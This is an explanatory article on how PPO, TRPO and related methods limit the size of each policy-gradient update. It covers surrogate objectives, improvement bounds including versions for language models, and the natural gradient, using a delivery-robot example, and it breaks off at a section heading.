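# Limits on how far each policy-gradient update may move, and the trade-off between stability and learning speed

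## Why can one policy-gradient update undo earlier learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Policy-gradient methods adjust that behaviour directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out well and lowering the probability of those that turned out badly. Researchers use them to train simulated robots, game-playing agents and large language models. An agent trained this way can lose in a few updates, sometimes in one, what it took thousands of trials to learn. The usual remedy is a proximity constraint, which limits how far each update may move the agent's behaviour from the behaviour that produced the training data.

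### The vocabulary in one example

A delivery robot carrying a parcel is at a junction of three corridors. The short corridor leads to the customer in two minutes and the long one in six. The third is a dead end, where the trip stops after four minutes without a delivery. The robot loses one point per minute and earns ten for a delivery.

The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here the junction. An *action* is a choice available in that state, here a corridor. A *reward* is the score for a single step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards from some point onward. In this example, the return is 8 for the short corridor, 4 for the long one and −4 for the dead end. Many treatments also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which the example leaves out. The *policy* gives the probability that the agent chooses each action in each state. If the robot chooses the short corridor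 with probability 0.5, the long one with probability 0.3 and the dead end with probability 0.2, its average return is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × (−4) = 4.4.

The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. The robot's three actions have advantages of 3.6, −0.4 and −8.4. Taking the long corridor delivers the parcel, but its advantage is slightly negative because the policy does a little better on average. Advantages change with the policy. If the robot mostly drove into the dead end, the long corridor would have a large positive advantage. In real problems, the agent has to estimate the policy's averages from sampled trips, often using a *critic*, a second neural network that predicts the return from each state.

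### The policy gradient

The policy is usually a neural network whose weights, θ, determine the probability of each action. Training moves θ in the direction that raises the expected return. But the return depends on an environment with no known equations, so there seems to be nothing to differentiate.

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way round this. The expected return is a sum over all possible trips τ of the trip's probability p(τ) times its return R(τ). Calculus gives ∇p = p ∇log p, so the gradient of the sum equals the average of R(τ) ∇log p(τ) over trips that the policy itself generates. The probability of a trip is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not depend on θ, so they vanish. Putting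 the advantage in place of the whole return keeps the average the same and cuts the noise. The result is the estimator that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper behind the widely used method PPO, take as their starting point:

g = average over sampled steps of [ ∇ log π(a | s) × A(s, a) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and A(s, a) is the estimated advantage. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled action more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in this direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The update multiplies g by a learning rate, or step size, and adds the result to θ.

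The robot's policy has one adjustable number per corridor, and a softmax converts these numbers to probabilities. The average gradient for each number is then the action's probability times its advantage: 1.8 for the short corridor, −0.12 for the long one and −1.68 for the dead end. The probability is a factor because an action contributes to the estimate only when the policy samples it.

### The loop between policy and data

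In supervised learning, the dataset is fixed before training begins. If a bad update makes a photograph classifier worse, the next batch still has the same mix of correctly labelled photographs, which pushes the weights back. In policy-gradient learning, the agent's policy determines what data it collects next, so a bad update harms both its behaviour and the data it could use to recover.

Suppose a door was shut during several of the robot's sampled trips down the short corridor, and the learning rate was high. The update leaves the policy with probabilities of 0.001 for the short corridor, 0.998 for the long one and 0.001 for the dead end. The door is now open again and the short corridor is still the better action, but a batch of 2,048 trips contains only about two examples of it, and about one batch in eight contains none. The average push toward the short corridor has fallen from 1.8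 to 0.004, a factor of about 450. The long corridor receives a push of almost the same size, because its return is also above the average, which occasional dead ends lower. At first, the short corridor's probability therefore barely rises relative to the long corridor's. The policy can recover, but only slowly, because so few trips sample the short corridor.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this a "vicious cycle" and measured it in a two-armed bandit, which has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. They ran a variant of the policy gradient that magnifies the update for rarely chosen actions, 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. As the step size rose, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the action with reward 0. Runs with larger steps also settled sooner.

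The experiment was partly set up to produce this failure, because Chung and colleagues compared each reward with −1 instead of the policy's average, so even the worthless action became more likely each time the agent tried it. Any fixed comparison value between 0 and 1 removes the problem in this bandit. But they also built a three-action case in which the comparison value that minimises the noise of the updates can still lead to permanent lock-in. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows more generally that an agent learning from its own samples cannot be certain of reaching the best policy unless it reacts slowly to poor actions that it keeps sampling. Chung and colleagues prove that in bandits the agent can also avoid lock-in if every action keeps a large enough chance of being sampled, but it then learns from data that its own policy did not produce.

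In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained policies to bid in five-round auctions against a rival who always bid 5. Bids below 5 win nothing and cost nothing, so a policy that loses every round earns exactly zero whatever it bids, and its returns can't show it how to improve. The most profitable bids are just above 5, so a policy moves closer to the losing bids as it learns. With an actor-critic method (a policy trained alongside a critic) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, all three runs improved, then dropped to near-zero reward and stayed there until training ended. At 10⁻⁷ the drop came much earlier. At 10⁻⁹ no run collapsed, but learning was so slow that the policies may not have come close enough to the losing bids before training ended.

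Each of those updates used a fresh batch, so the loop can undo learning without stale data. In one collapsing run that Kumar and colleagues analyzed, the true value of a bid was about 10 just below the threshold and about 15 just above it, but the critic estimated roughly 0 and −5. Because the critic ranked the two in the wrong order, a smaller step would still have moved the policy in the wrong direction. The evidence is thin (three runs per setting, very small networks), but it suggests that a cap on update size can't be expected to prevent every such collapse.

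The result of a single policy-gradient update can depend heavily on which data it uses, even in PPO, which is designed to keep each new policy close to the previous one. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) took trained PPO agents, updated each one separately on many small batches, and recorded the return after each update. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, the returns had a standard deviation of 799 points. A version of PPO with a modified critic reduced this to 196 at comparable average returns, so the spread was not just a property of the task.

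### Reusing a batch

The formula for g justifies only one update per batch, because it averages over actions drawn from the current policy and the update changes that policy. Discarding the batch after one update wastes time, since collecting data is often the slow part of training. A simulator has to run, or a language model has to write out whole answers. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots for a million time steps in batches of 2,048, which makes about 488 batches. Instead of making one update per batch, they went through each batch ten times in portions of 64 samples, which gives 320 updates per batch and about 156,000 in total, rather than 488.

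Only the first of those 320 updates uses *on-policy* data, meaning data collected by the policy being updated. The rest use *off-policy* data, because the policy has changed from the *old policy* that collected them. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists PPO as an on-policy method, which is fair as a description of its aim, since the two policies start out identical and PPO tries to keep them close. Without such a limit, they quickly diverge. The advantage estimates stay fixed while the updates repeat, so an action that did well once by chance is reinforced ten times. Schulman and colleagues report that repeated steps on one batch often lead to "destructively large policy updates". When they removed every constraint, the average score over seven simulated tasks was −0.39, on a scale where 0 is an untrained random policy and 1 is the best result obtained. The average was negative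 because of one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, where training left the agent far worse than it began.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Three quantities describe the difference between an old policy and a new one. Suppose an update changes the robot's action probabilities from their original values to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Corridor | Old policy | New policy | Probability ratio | Share of KL divergence | Share of total variation |
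|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.091 | 0.05 |
| Long | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead end | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.05 |
| Whole policy | 1 | 1 | | 0.047 | 0.10 |

The *probability ratio* for an action sampled in a given state is the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's. Multiplying each sample's advantage by its ratio and averaging over the old batch gives an estimate of how well the new policy would do, without collecting a new batch. This estimate is the *surrogate objective*. For the robot it is 0.5 × 1.2 × 3.6 + 0.3 × 1.0 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 0.5 × (−8.4) = 1.2, which equals the rise in average return from 4.4 to 5.6.

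The match is exact only because the example has a single state. In longer tasks the new policy also reaches different states. The ratio does not correct for this, but the resulting error has a known bound. Sampling noise is also a problem. If the old policy chose the short corridor with probability 0.001 and the new one chooses it with probability 0.5, each of the two short trips in the batch counts 500 times. Shen and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the policies drift apart.

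The *KL divergence* measures how much two distributions differ by averaging the logarithm of their ratio under the first distribution. Here it is the sum over corridors of old × ln(old / new), or 0.047. Swapping the old and new policies gives a different value, 0.040. The *total variation distance* is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The robot's update moved 0.1 from the dead end to the short corridor, so the distance is 0.1. This distance equals half the average of |ratio − 1| under the old policy, so it is easy to estimate from a batch. By comparison, the update that ruined the robot's policy has a KL divergence of 3.8 and a total variation distance of 0.70.

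### Too small or too large

In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted reward along the gradient direction in 27 standard environments. In almost all of them they found occasional "cliffs", where reward holds steady or rises for a short distance and then falls sharply. They estimated each gradient from a million steps of experience, so the falls probably came from going too far in a good direction, not from noise in the gradient. Taking tiny steps would reduce this risk but slow learning.

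Sullivan and colleagues then restarted training from 12 saved agents facing a cliff and 12 that were not, using PPO and A2C, an actor-critic method with no proximity constraint. In one typical setting, a few A2C updates reduced reward by 7.0% at the cliffs and raised it by 4.4% elsewhere, while PPO's reward changed by 0.2% or less in both places. They concluded that PPO avoids the cliffs, which it did, but it also made none of A2C's gains elsewhere. The two methods differ in more than the constraint, and the drops were far from total collapse, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. Still, the same trade-off applies throughout policy-gradient learning. Steps that are too small waste data that are hard to collect, and steps that are too large risk a collapse that the agent may not be able to recover from using its own data.

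Proximity constraints come in three kinds. A hard limit, as in trust region policy optimization (TRPO), rules out any update whose KL divergence from the old policy exceeds a set amount. A penalty subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the surrogate objective, so a large change must raise expected reward enough to offset the penalty. Ratio clipping, used in proximal policy optimization (PPO), removes the incentive to change an action's probability further once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a set interval, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

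## Why does staying close to the old policy make its data safer to learn from?

The probability ratio corrects old data for the new policy's different choices, but not for the different states that those choices lead to. Keeping the two policies close limits both the resulting error and the noise that the ratios add.

### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for how much one policy outperforms another. Write J(π) for the expected return of the old policy π, and J(π′) for that of the new policy π′. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. The formula is then

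J(π′) − J(π) = average over trips by π′ of [ A(s₀, a₀) + γ A(s₁, a₁) + γ² A(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where A is the old policy's advantage. In other words, let the new policy act and add up the advantages of its actions, measured against the old policy.

The proof works by cancellation. Let V(s) be the old policy's average return from state s. The advantage of an action is the average of reward + γV(next state) − V(current state). When these terms are added along a trajectory of the new policy, with each step discounted by a further factor of γ, every V cancels except −V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's average return from s₀.

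Grouping the sum by state shows what a learner would need to know:

J(π′) − J(π) = Σ over states of d′(s) × [ Σ over actions of π′(a | s) A(s, a) ]

Here d′(s) is the expected number of visits the new policy makes to state s, with later visits discounted. The network gives π′(a | s) directly, and the old batch yields estimates of A(s, a). But counting visits to estimate d′(s) requires running the new policy. Each update on a reused batch produces another new policy, and running every one would mean collecting the extra data that reuse is meant to avoid.

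### The surrogate objective

The surrogate objective replaces the new policy's visits d′ with the old policy's visits d:

L(π′) = J(π) + Σ over states of d(s) × [ Σ over actions of π′(a | s) A(s, a) ]

The inner sum equals the average of ratio × advantage over actions that the old policy sampled, so the old batch is enough to estimate L.

L and J are equal at the old policy, because a policy's average advantage over its own actions is zero in every state. Their slopes there are also equal. A small change to the policy affects J by changing the choices made in each state and how often the agent visits each state. The surrogate L leaves out only the effect of the changed visits, which is the change in visits to each state times the average advantage there. Because that average is zero at the old policy, the omitted effect is zero to first order. A small enough step that raises L therefore raises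 J, but the equal slopes don't determine how small the step must be.

Suppose the delivery robot can take a main corridor, with a return of 4, or a side door to a landing. From the landing, a ramp gives a return of 10 and a staircase gives −10, because the robot falls. The old policy takes the side door on 1% of trips and then chooses the ramp 95% of the time, so reaching the landing is worth 9 on average. The side door therefore has a large positive advantage, and an update raises its probability by 0.5. But one neural network makes both choices, and the same change in weights happens to lower the probability of the ramp by 0.5. Side effects like this are normal. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, the paper that introduced TRPO, that with approximate methods an update will typically make the policy worse in some states.

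| | Old policy | Large update | Update a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the side door | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Probability of the ramp, once on the landing | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Surrogate objective | 4.05 | 6.45 | 4.29 |
| True average return | 4.05 | 1.45 | 4.24 |
| Error of the surrogate | 0 | 5.00 | 0.05 |

After the large update, the landing is worth −1 instead of 9. The surrogate counts this 10-point loss on only 1% of trips, because the old policy reached the landing that often, but the new policy reaches it on 51% of trips. The surrogate therefore rises by 2.4 while the true return falls by 2.6.

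If the update is a tenth as large, the rise in the surrogate shrinks tenfold, from 2.4 to 0.24, but the error shrinks a hundredfold, from 5 to 0.05. This is because the error comes from the change in how often the policy visits each state multiplied by the change in how it acts there, and both shrink with the update.

### Bounding the error

Schulman and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in general. Let α be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and ε the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. In their proof, both policies run on the same random numbers, arranged so that they choose the same action as often as possible. In any state, they then choose different actions with probability at most α.

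As long as the two have never disagreed, they are in the same state. The probability that they have disagreed at least once before step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, which is roughly αt when α is small. The new policy's average advantage in any state is at most 2αε in size, because the old policy's average is zero and only the disagreements contribute. So at step t the surrogate can be wrong by at most 4αε × (1 − (1 − α)ᵗ). Adding this up over all steps, with discounting, gives

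J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − [4εγ / (1 − γ)²] × α²

The square of the total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence, so the bound also holds in the form that TRPO starts from:

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C × (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

The error depends on α² because it arises only when the two policies disagree at least twice. The surrogate already accounts for a single disagreement, since it correctly values the new action and assumes that the old policy carries on afterwards. The factor ε measures how much one action can matter, and the factor γ makes the penalty vanish when only the immediate reward counts, as in a task with a single state. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. It is squared because the policies can first disagree at any of those steps and again at any later step. At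 γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times ε, which is large enough to permit only very small updates.

The bound can guarantee improvement because its right-hand side equals J(π) when the new policy is the same as the old one. Any candidate that raises the right-hand side above J(π) must therefore have a higher true return than the old policy. With exact advantages, if a learner maximised the right-hand side at every update, its return would never fall.

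The constants vary between papers. Kakade and Langford had 2 where Schulman and colleagues have 4, but they defined ε differently and covered only new policies that mix the old policy with another. For that case, they report a two-state example in which their bound is exact. Schulman and colleagues also used a loose conversion from total variation distance to KL divergence. The standard conversion, Pinsker's inequality, bounds the squared distance by half the KL divergence, which would halve C. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, quote the total variation form with 2 in place of 4, but they still define ε as the largest absolute advantage, for which the 2015 proof supports 4.

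The bound has a more serious weakness as γ approaches 1. Multiplying a discounted return by 1 − γ turns it into an average per step, which should remain finite. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) proves that the guaranteed improvement falls to minus infinity even after this scaling. This is a defect of the bound, since a discount factor near 1 does not by itself make small updates dangerous. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) replaces it with one that changes continuously with γ and converges to a usable bound on the long-run average reward.

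### From the largest change to the average change

Nobody can check the largest KL divergence over every state of a large problem. TRPO limits the average over the states in the batch instead, which Schulman and colleagues called a heuristic. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, supplied a justification two years later. They proved that

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ [1 / (1 − γ)] × average over old states of [ Ā(s) − (2γε′ / (1 − γ)) × TV(s) ]

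Here Ā(s) is the new policy's average advantage in state s, TV(s) is the total variation distance between the two policies in that state, and ε′ is the largest absolute value of Ā(s) in any state. The penalty shrinks roughly with the square of the change in policy, because ε′ also shrinks as the policies get closer. Replacing ε′ with its upper limit, 2αε, recovers the bound of Schulman and colleagues.

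In the central step of the proof, Achiam and colleagues showed that the total variation distance between the states the two policies visit is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average distance between their action probabilities, measured on the old policy's states. Old data stay usable because they can be used to estimate this upper limit, even though they don't reveal the shift in states itself.

The upper bound is high, though. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 99, so an average change of 0.01 in action probabilities could in principle move 99% of the agent's visits to other states. The same problem weakens the guarantee that Achiam and colleagues derived for a trust region step. If the average KL divergence is at most δ, the return falls by no more than √(2δ) γε′/(1 − γ)². With the settings in their experiments, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, this limit is about 5,600ε′. That is weaker than the limit of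 ε′/(1 − γ), or 200ε′, that the performance difference lemma gives with no proximity constraint. The theory supports staying close to the old policy, but it does not justify the particular limits that people use.

In *Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization*, Touati, Zhang and colleagues (2020) limit the shift in states directly. They argue that the surrogate is valid only while both policies visit states with similar probabilities, and that limiting the change in action probabilities instead loosens the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). They therefore expect methods such as TRPO and PPO to be less stable on long tasks. Their method trains an extra network on old data to estimate how far the new policy's state visits have moved, and adds this estimate to PPO as a penalty. They report gains in stability and final reward on simulated control tasks. However, the estimate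 is learned and can be wrong, whereas the change in action probabilities can be computed exactly from the two policy networks.

### The noise in importance weights

In principle, the error from changed states can be avoided by weighting each trip by the product of the probability ratios of all its actions. This *importance weight* corrects for both actions and states, because how likely a policy is to follow a given trip depends on its action probabilities at every step. With these weights, old data give an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return however far apart the two policies are, provided that the old policy gives some probability to every action the new one might take. In practice, however, the estimate is too noisy for this method to be practical.

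The average of a probability ratio under the old policy is always 1. Its noise depends on its *second moment*, the average of its square, which is 1 when the policies are identical and rises as they become more different. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with probability 0.5 each, and the new policy uses 0.55 and 0.45. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and the average of their squares is 1.01. If every step of a trip is like this, the weight of a T-step trip has a second moment of 1.01ᵀ, which is about 2.7 for 100 steps and about 21,000 for 1,000 steps.

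A common rule of thumb estimates how many fresh samples would be equally informative by dividing the number of samples by the second moment of their weights. A batch of 2,048 trips of 100 steps is then as informative as about 760 fresh trips. If the trips have 1,000 steps, the batch is only as informative as a tenth of one fresh trip, because a handful of trips with enormous weights almost entirely determine the estimate. Both figures are for a modest policy change, with a KL divergence of about 0.005 per step, half the limit of 0.01 that Schulman and colleagues used in their TRPO experiments.

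Old data can't replace exploration that the old policy didn't do. Kakade and Langford described an extreme case, a chain of 50 states with the goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A policy that chooses at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal, while one that always chooses the correct action needs about 50. If the random policy happened to make that direct trip, the trip's importance weight would be about 3⁵⁰, or more than 10²³.

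The surrogate avoids most of this noise by weighting each action by its own ratio only, not by the ratios of earlier actions. In the example, the second moment of each weight stays at 1.01 however long the trip is. But the surrogate also ignores how the new policy changes which states are visited, which causes the bias that the bounds above describe. Staying close to the old policy keeps that bias small and usually keeps the single ratios from becoming extreme.

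An update can stay close to the old policy and still make the estimates noisy. Suppose it raises one rare action's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 and scales the others down slightly. The total variation distance is about 0.01 and the KL divergence is 0.0095, within TRPO's limit. But the rare action's ratio is 100, and the second moment of the ratio almost doubles, to 1.98. KL divergence and total variation distance depend mainly on how much probability moves, while the variance also depends on how unlikely the action was under the old policy.

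### The bound for language models

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Training usually gives one reward for the finished answer and does not discount, so γ = 1 and the classical bound divides by zero.

Qi and colleagues derived a version for this setting. The expected reward of the new policy minus that of the old one is exactly the average, over answers written by the old policy, of

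R × Σ over tokens t of (ratio of token t − 1) × (product of the ratios of all later tokens)

where R is the answer's reward. The product of later ratios is the noisy kind of weight described above. Replacing it with 1 gives the surrogate. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, identify this replacement as the error that a proximity constraint has to control. For answers of up to T tokens, with ξ the largest absolute reward, Qi and colleagues proved that

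J(π′) − J(π) ≥ surrogate gain − 2ξ T(T − 1) × (largest total variation distance at any token)²

The answer's length serves as the effective horizon. The two-corridor robot fits this setting with T = 2 and ξ = 10, so the penalty is 40 times the squared distance, or 10 for the large update and 0.1 for the small one. Both penalties are twice the actual errors in the table. The small update's surrogate gain of 0.24 exceeds its penalty by 0.14, so the bound guarantees at least that much improvement, and the true improvement is 0.19. The bound correctly gives no guarantee of improvement for the large update.

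The bound is much less useful for long answers. For 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty is about 2 million times the square of the largest total variation distance. It exceeds 1, the largest possible improvement, once that distance passes about 0.0007, which means moving 0.07% of the probability at a single token position. Beyond that point, the bound can guarantee an improvement only if the surrogate predicts one larger than the rewards allow.

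Qi and colleagues also proved an average form, in which the penalty is 4ξ times the expected sum of the distances over all tokens. Which form is better depends on how the update spreads its changes. If it changes every token of a 1,000-token answer slightly and equally, the average form is better only when both penalties are already far above 1. If it moves 0.03 of the probability at each of five tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, the sum is 0.15, so the average form's penalty is 0.6, while the other form's is about 1,800.

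Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tighten the bound for long answers. For 4,096 tokens, a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token and a reward of at most 1, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677. Instead of adding up a total variation distance for each token, they bound the distance between the old and new policies over the whole text so far. The KL divergence of a text grows at most in proportion to its length, and the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so the bound on the distance grows with the square root of the length. The penalty then grows as T^1.5 instead of T², which reduces the error from 1,677 to 35. If the KL divergence of the complete answer is also only 0.01, another of their bounds gives 8.2, and measuring total variation directly can reduce this to 4.1.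 That is still more than the largest possible gain, so the bound can't guarantee an improvement at these settings, and the policy would have to change less for it to be useful.

Mao and colleagues found that a change at token t contributes to the error bound in proportion to T − t, the number of tokens still to come. In a 1,000-token answer, a change to the first token can affect 999 later ones, while a change to the last affects none. The same limit on every token is therefore too loose at the start of an answer or too strict at the end. Qi and colleagues built a training method, DPPO, that limits the measured change in the whole next-token distribution instead of clipping ratios.

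### What closeness does not cure

*Wrong advantage estimates.* The guarantees assume that the learner knows the old policy's advantages exactly. If the estimates are wrong by up to e, the surrogate's gain in each state can be wrong by up to 2αe, where α is again the largest change in policy. Both this error and the gain are proportional to α, so a smaller update shrinks them in the same proportion, whereas the error from changed states falls with the square of α and becomes negligible. If a critic valued the landing at 3 instead of 9, the side door would look worse than the main corridor, and every update, however small, would steer the robot away from its best route. The auction agents that collapsed in the last section had this kind of critic.

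Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration makes small moves towards a better policy, and guarantees improvement only until the best available improvement is smaller than the error in finding it. The algorithm in *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) can also fail to improve the policy when its value estimates are poor, and the suggested remedy is to run more trials from the states the agent visits. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), the guarantees of conservative policy iteration often fail when a function approximator such as a neural network estimates the values, and training can then diverge, oscillate or settle on a poor policy.

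The surrogate is an average over everything the old policy might do, but the learner must estimate it from a limited sample. In Kakade and Langford's analysis, the number of trips needed to estimate an improvement grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, so halving the error takes four times the data. Rare events are the hardest to measure. The old robot policy takes the stairs on one trip in 2,000, so more than a third of batches of 2,048 trips contain no fall. Those batches give the learner no direct evidence that lowering the ramp's probability is dangerous. Schulman and colleagues collected between 50,000 and a million simulated steps for each TRPO update in their control experiments, compared with 2,048 in the PPO experiments.

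A limit on the average change can still allow large changes in rarely visited states. Li and colleagues give an example in which the KL divergence is 1 in a single context, which occurs with probability p, and 0 everywhere else. The average is then p, which can be arbitrarily small, but the maximum is still 1, so no limit on the average can guarantee a limit on the maximum. The average form of the bound from Achiam and colleagues does not remove this difficulty, because its ε′ is still a maximum over all states, including those missing from the batch.

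This can also do lasting harm to the robot's policy. Suppose an update lowers the probability of the ramp from 0.95 to 0.45 and doesn't change the choice at the side door. The KL divergence on the landing is 0.59, but the robot goes there on only 1% of trips, so the average is about 0.006, which is within TRPO's limit of 0.01. The average return drops by only 0.1. But the landing is now worth −1 instead of 9, so the next batch will correctly show that the side door is a bad choice, and the robot will learn to avoid the only route to the ramp. In their experiments, Schulman and colleagues found that limiting the average worked about as well as limiting the maximum, which suggests that such cases were uncommon or mild in those tasks.

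## How does a limit on KL divergence set the size of an update?

The same change in a network's weights can leave one policy almost unchanged and transform another. Taking small steps in the weights is therefore a poor way to keep a new policy close to the old one, though it is the simplest.

### Why small steps in the weights are not enough

A policy for a simulated robot usually chooses continuous actions, such as the torque at each joint. The network outputs a mean, and the agent samples its action from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around that mean, with standard deviation σ. If an update moves the mean by Δ and leaves σ unchanged, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is Δ²/(2σ²).

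Suppose an update moves the mean of a Gaussian policy by 0.1. If the standard deviation σ is 1, the KL divergence is 0.005, and about 4% of the probability moves. If σ is 0.1, the divergence is 0.5, and 38% of the probability moves, even though the change in the weights can be identical. Policies also tend to become less random during training, as OpenAI's tutorial Spinning Up points out, so a learning rate that is safe early on can become too high.

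The units of the weights cause a similar problem. Suppose the mean equals a certain weight, and a programmer rewrites the network so that the mean equals ten times that weight. The network can still represent the same policies, but the gradient for that weight is now ten times as large, and each unit of change in the weight moves the mean ten times as far. The same learning rate therefore moves the mean 100 times as far. Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, objected to the ordinary gradient on these grounds and proposed a replacement.

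### The natural gradient

The ordinary gradient is the direction of steepest improvement for a step of fixed length in the weights. Kakade instead measured the length of a step by how much it changes the policy. For a small change Δ in the weights,

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

This approximation has no constant term, because the divergence between identical policies is zero. It has no linear term either, because zero is the lowest possible value and the slope at a minimum is zero. F is the *Fisher information matrix*, with one row and one column per weight:

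F = average over sampled steps of [ ∇ log π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s)ᵀ ]

For the Gaussian policy's mean, F is the single number 1/σ², and the approximation again gives Δ²/(2σ²). The direction that improves the return fastest per unit of KL divergence is F⁻¹g, the *natural gradient*. It takes smaller steps in weights that affect the policy more strongly. In the rewritten network above, F is 100 times as large, which cancels the hundredfold change in the step.

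For the delivery robot, the ordinary gradient pushed the three corridors' numbers by 1.8, −0.12 and −1.68. The natural gradient drops the probability factor, so it pushes them by their advantages, which are 3.6, −0.4 and −8.4. After the bad update cut the short corridor's probability to 0.001, the ordinary gradient pushed that corridor's number up by 0.004, while the natural gradient would push it up by 4.0.

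That would make recovery much faster if the robot knew its advantages exactly. In practice it must estimate them from the two or so short trips in each batch, and the natural gradient magnifies the effect of each of those trips about 1,000 times. Chung and colleagues' bandit agents magnified rare actions in the same way, and some of them settled permanently on the worthless action. Implementations usually add a small constant to the diagonal of F, because F becomes almost impossible to invert when a policy is nearly deterministic. Spinning Up adds 0.1 by default, which would cut the magnification for the short corridor from about 1,000 to about 10.

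Kakade tested the natural gradient on a problem with two states. Staying in the first state gave a reward of 1 per step, staying in the second gave 2, and switching gave nothing. The agent initially spent 80% of its time in the first state. With the ordinary gradient, an agent learns faster in states it visits more, so it quickly learned to stay in the first state. Its visits to the second fell to about one step in ten million, and its reward stayed near 1 for a very long time. The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times sooner, although the ordinary gradient improved faster at the beginning. Kakade computed these gradients exactly, so the result leaves out the sampling noise that the natural gradient magnifies. In Tetris, where the agent learned from samples, the natural gradient improved greatly within 100 updates while the ordinary gradient made little progress.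 An older method that switched directly to the action with the highest estimated value learned even faster, but its performance later fell sharply.

### TRPO's update, step by step

The natural gradient gives the direction of a step but not its length. TRPO sets the length from a limit δ on the average KL divergence. For each batch, Schulman and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Collect data with the old policy, estimate the advantages, and compute g, the gradient of the surrogate objective. At the old policy, g equals the ordinary policy gradient.
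2. Replace the surrogate with its linear approximation, gᵀΔ, and the KL divergence with its quadratic one, ½ΔᵀFΔ. The task is now to make gᵀΔ as large as possible while ½ΔᵀFΔ stays at or below δ.
3. Find the direction F⁻¹g.
4. Stretch or shrink the step until its approximate divergence is exactly δ, which gives Δ = √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) × F⁻¹g.
5. Test the step on the actual surrogate and the actual KL divergence. If the surrogate has not improved or the divergence exceeds δ, shorten the step and test again.

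Step 3 would be impractical if it required writing out F. The network that Schulman and colleagues trained on Atari games had 33,500 weights, which is tiny by current standards, but its Fisher matrix has more than 1.1 billion entries. They used the *conjugate gradient* method, which solves Fx = g iteratively and needs only the product of F with a vector in each round. One such product takes about as much computation as a gradient. Ten rounds were enough, and more did not speed up learning. The products would still have taken over 90% of the computing time, so the team estimated them on a tenth of the batch, which reduced the extra computation to about that of one gradient.

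For the Gaussian policy, the formula in step 4 gives a step of σ√(2δ) in the mean. With δ = 0.01, the mean moves by 0.14 when σ is 1 and by 0.014 when σ is 0.1. The size of the gradient cancels out, so doubling every reward leaves the step unchanged, and nobody has to retune it when the scale of the rewards changes. But a batch whose gradient is mostly noise also produces a full-length step.

The line search in step 5 corrects for errors in the approximations. Suppose an update changes the logarithm of σ by u and leaves the mean unchanged. The KL divergence is u + ½e^(−2u) − ½, and its quadratic approximation is u². If the gradient points towards a narrower policy, then with δ = 0.01 the formula gives u = −0.1, but the actual divergence is 0.0107, slightly over the limit. Spinning Up multiplies a rejected step by 0.8, and u = −0.08 gives 0.0068, which passes. The same tutorial says the search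 usually accepts the first step and rarely shortens it more than once. But Schulman and colleagues found that without the search, TRPO occasionally took a huge step that ruined the policy.

### The first TRPO results

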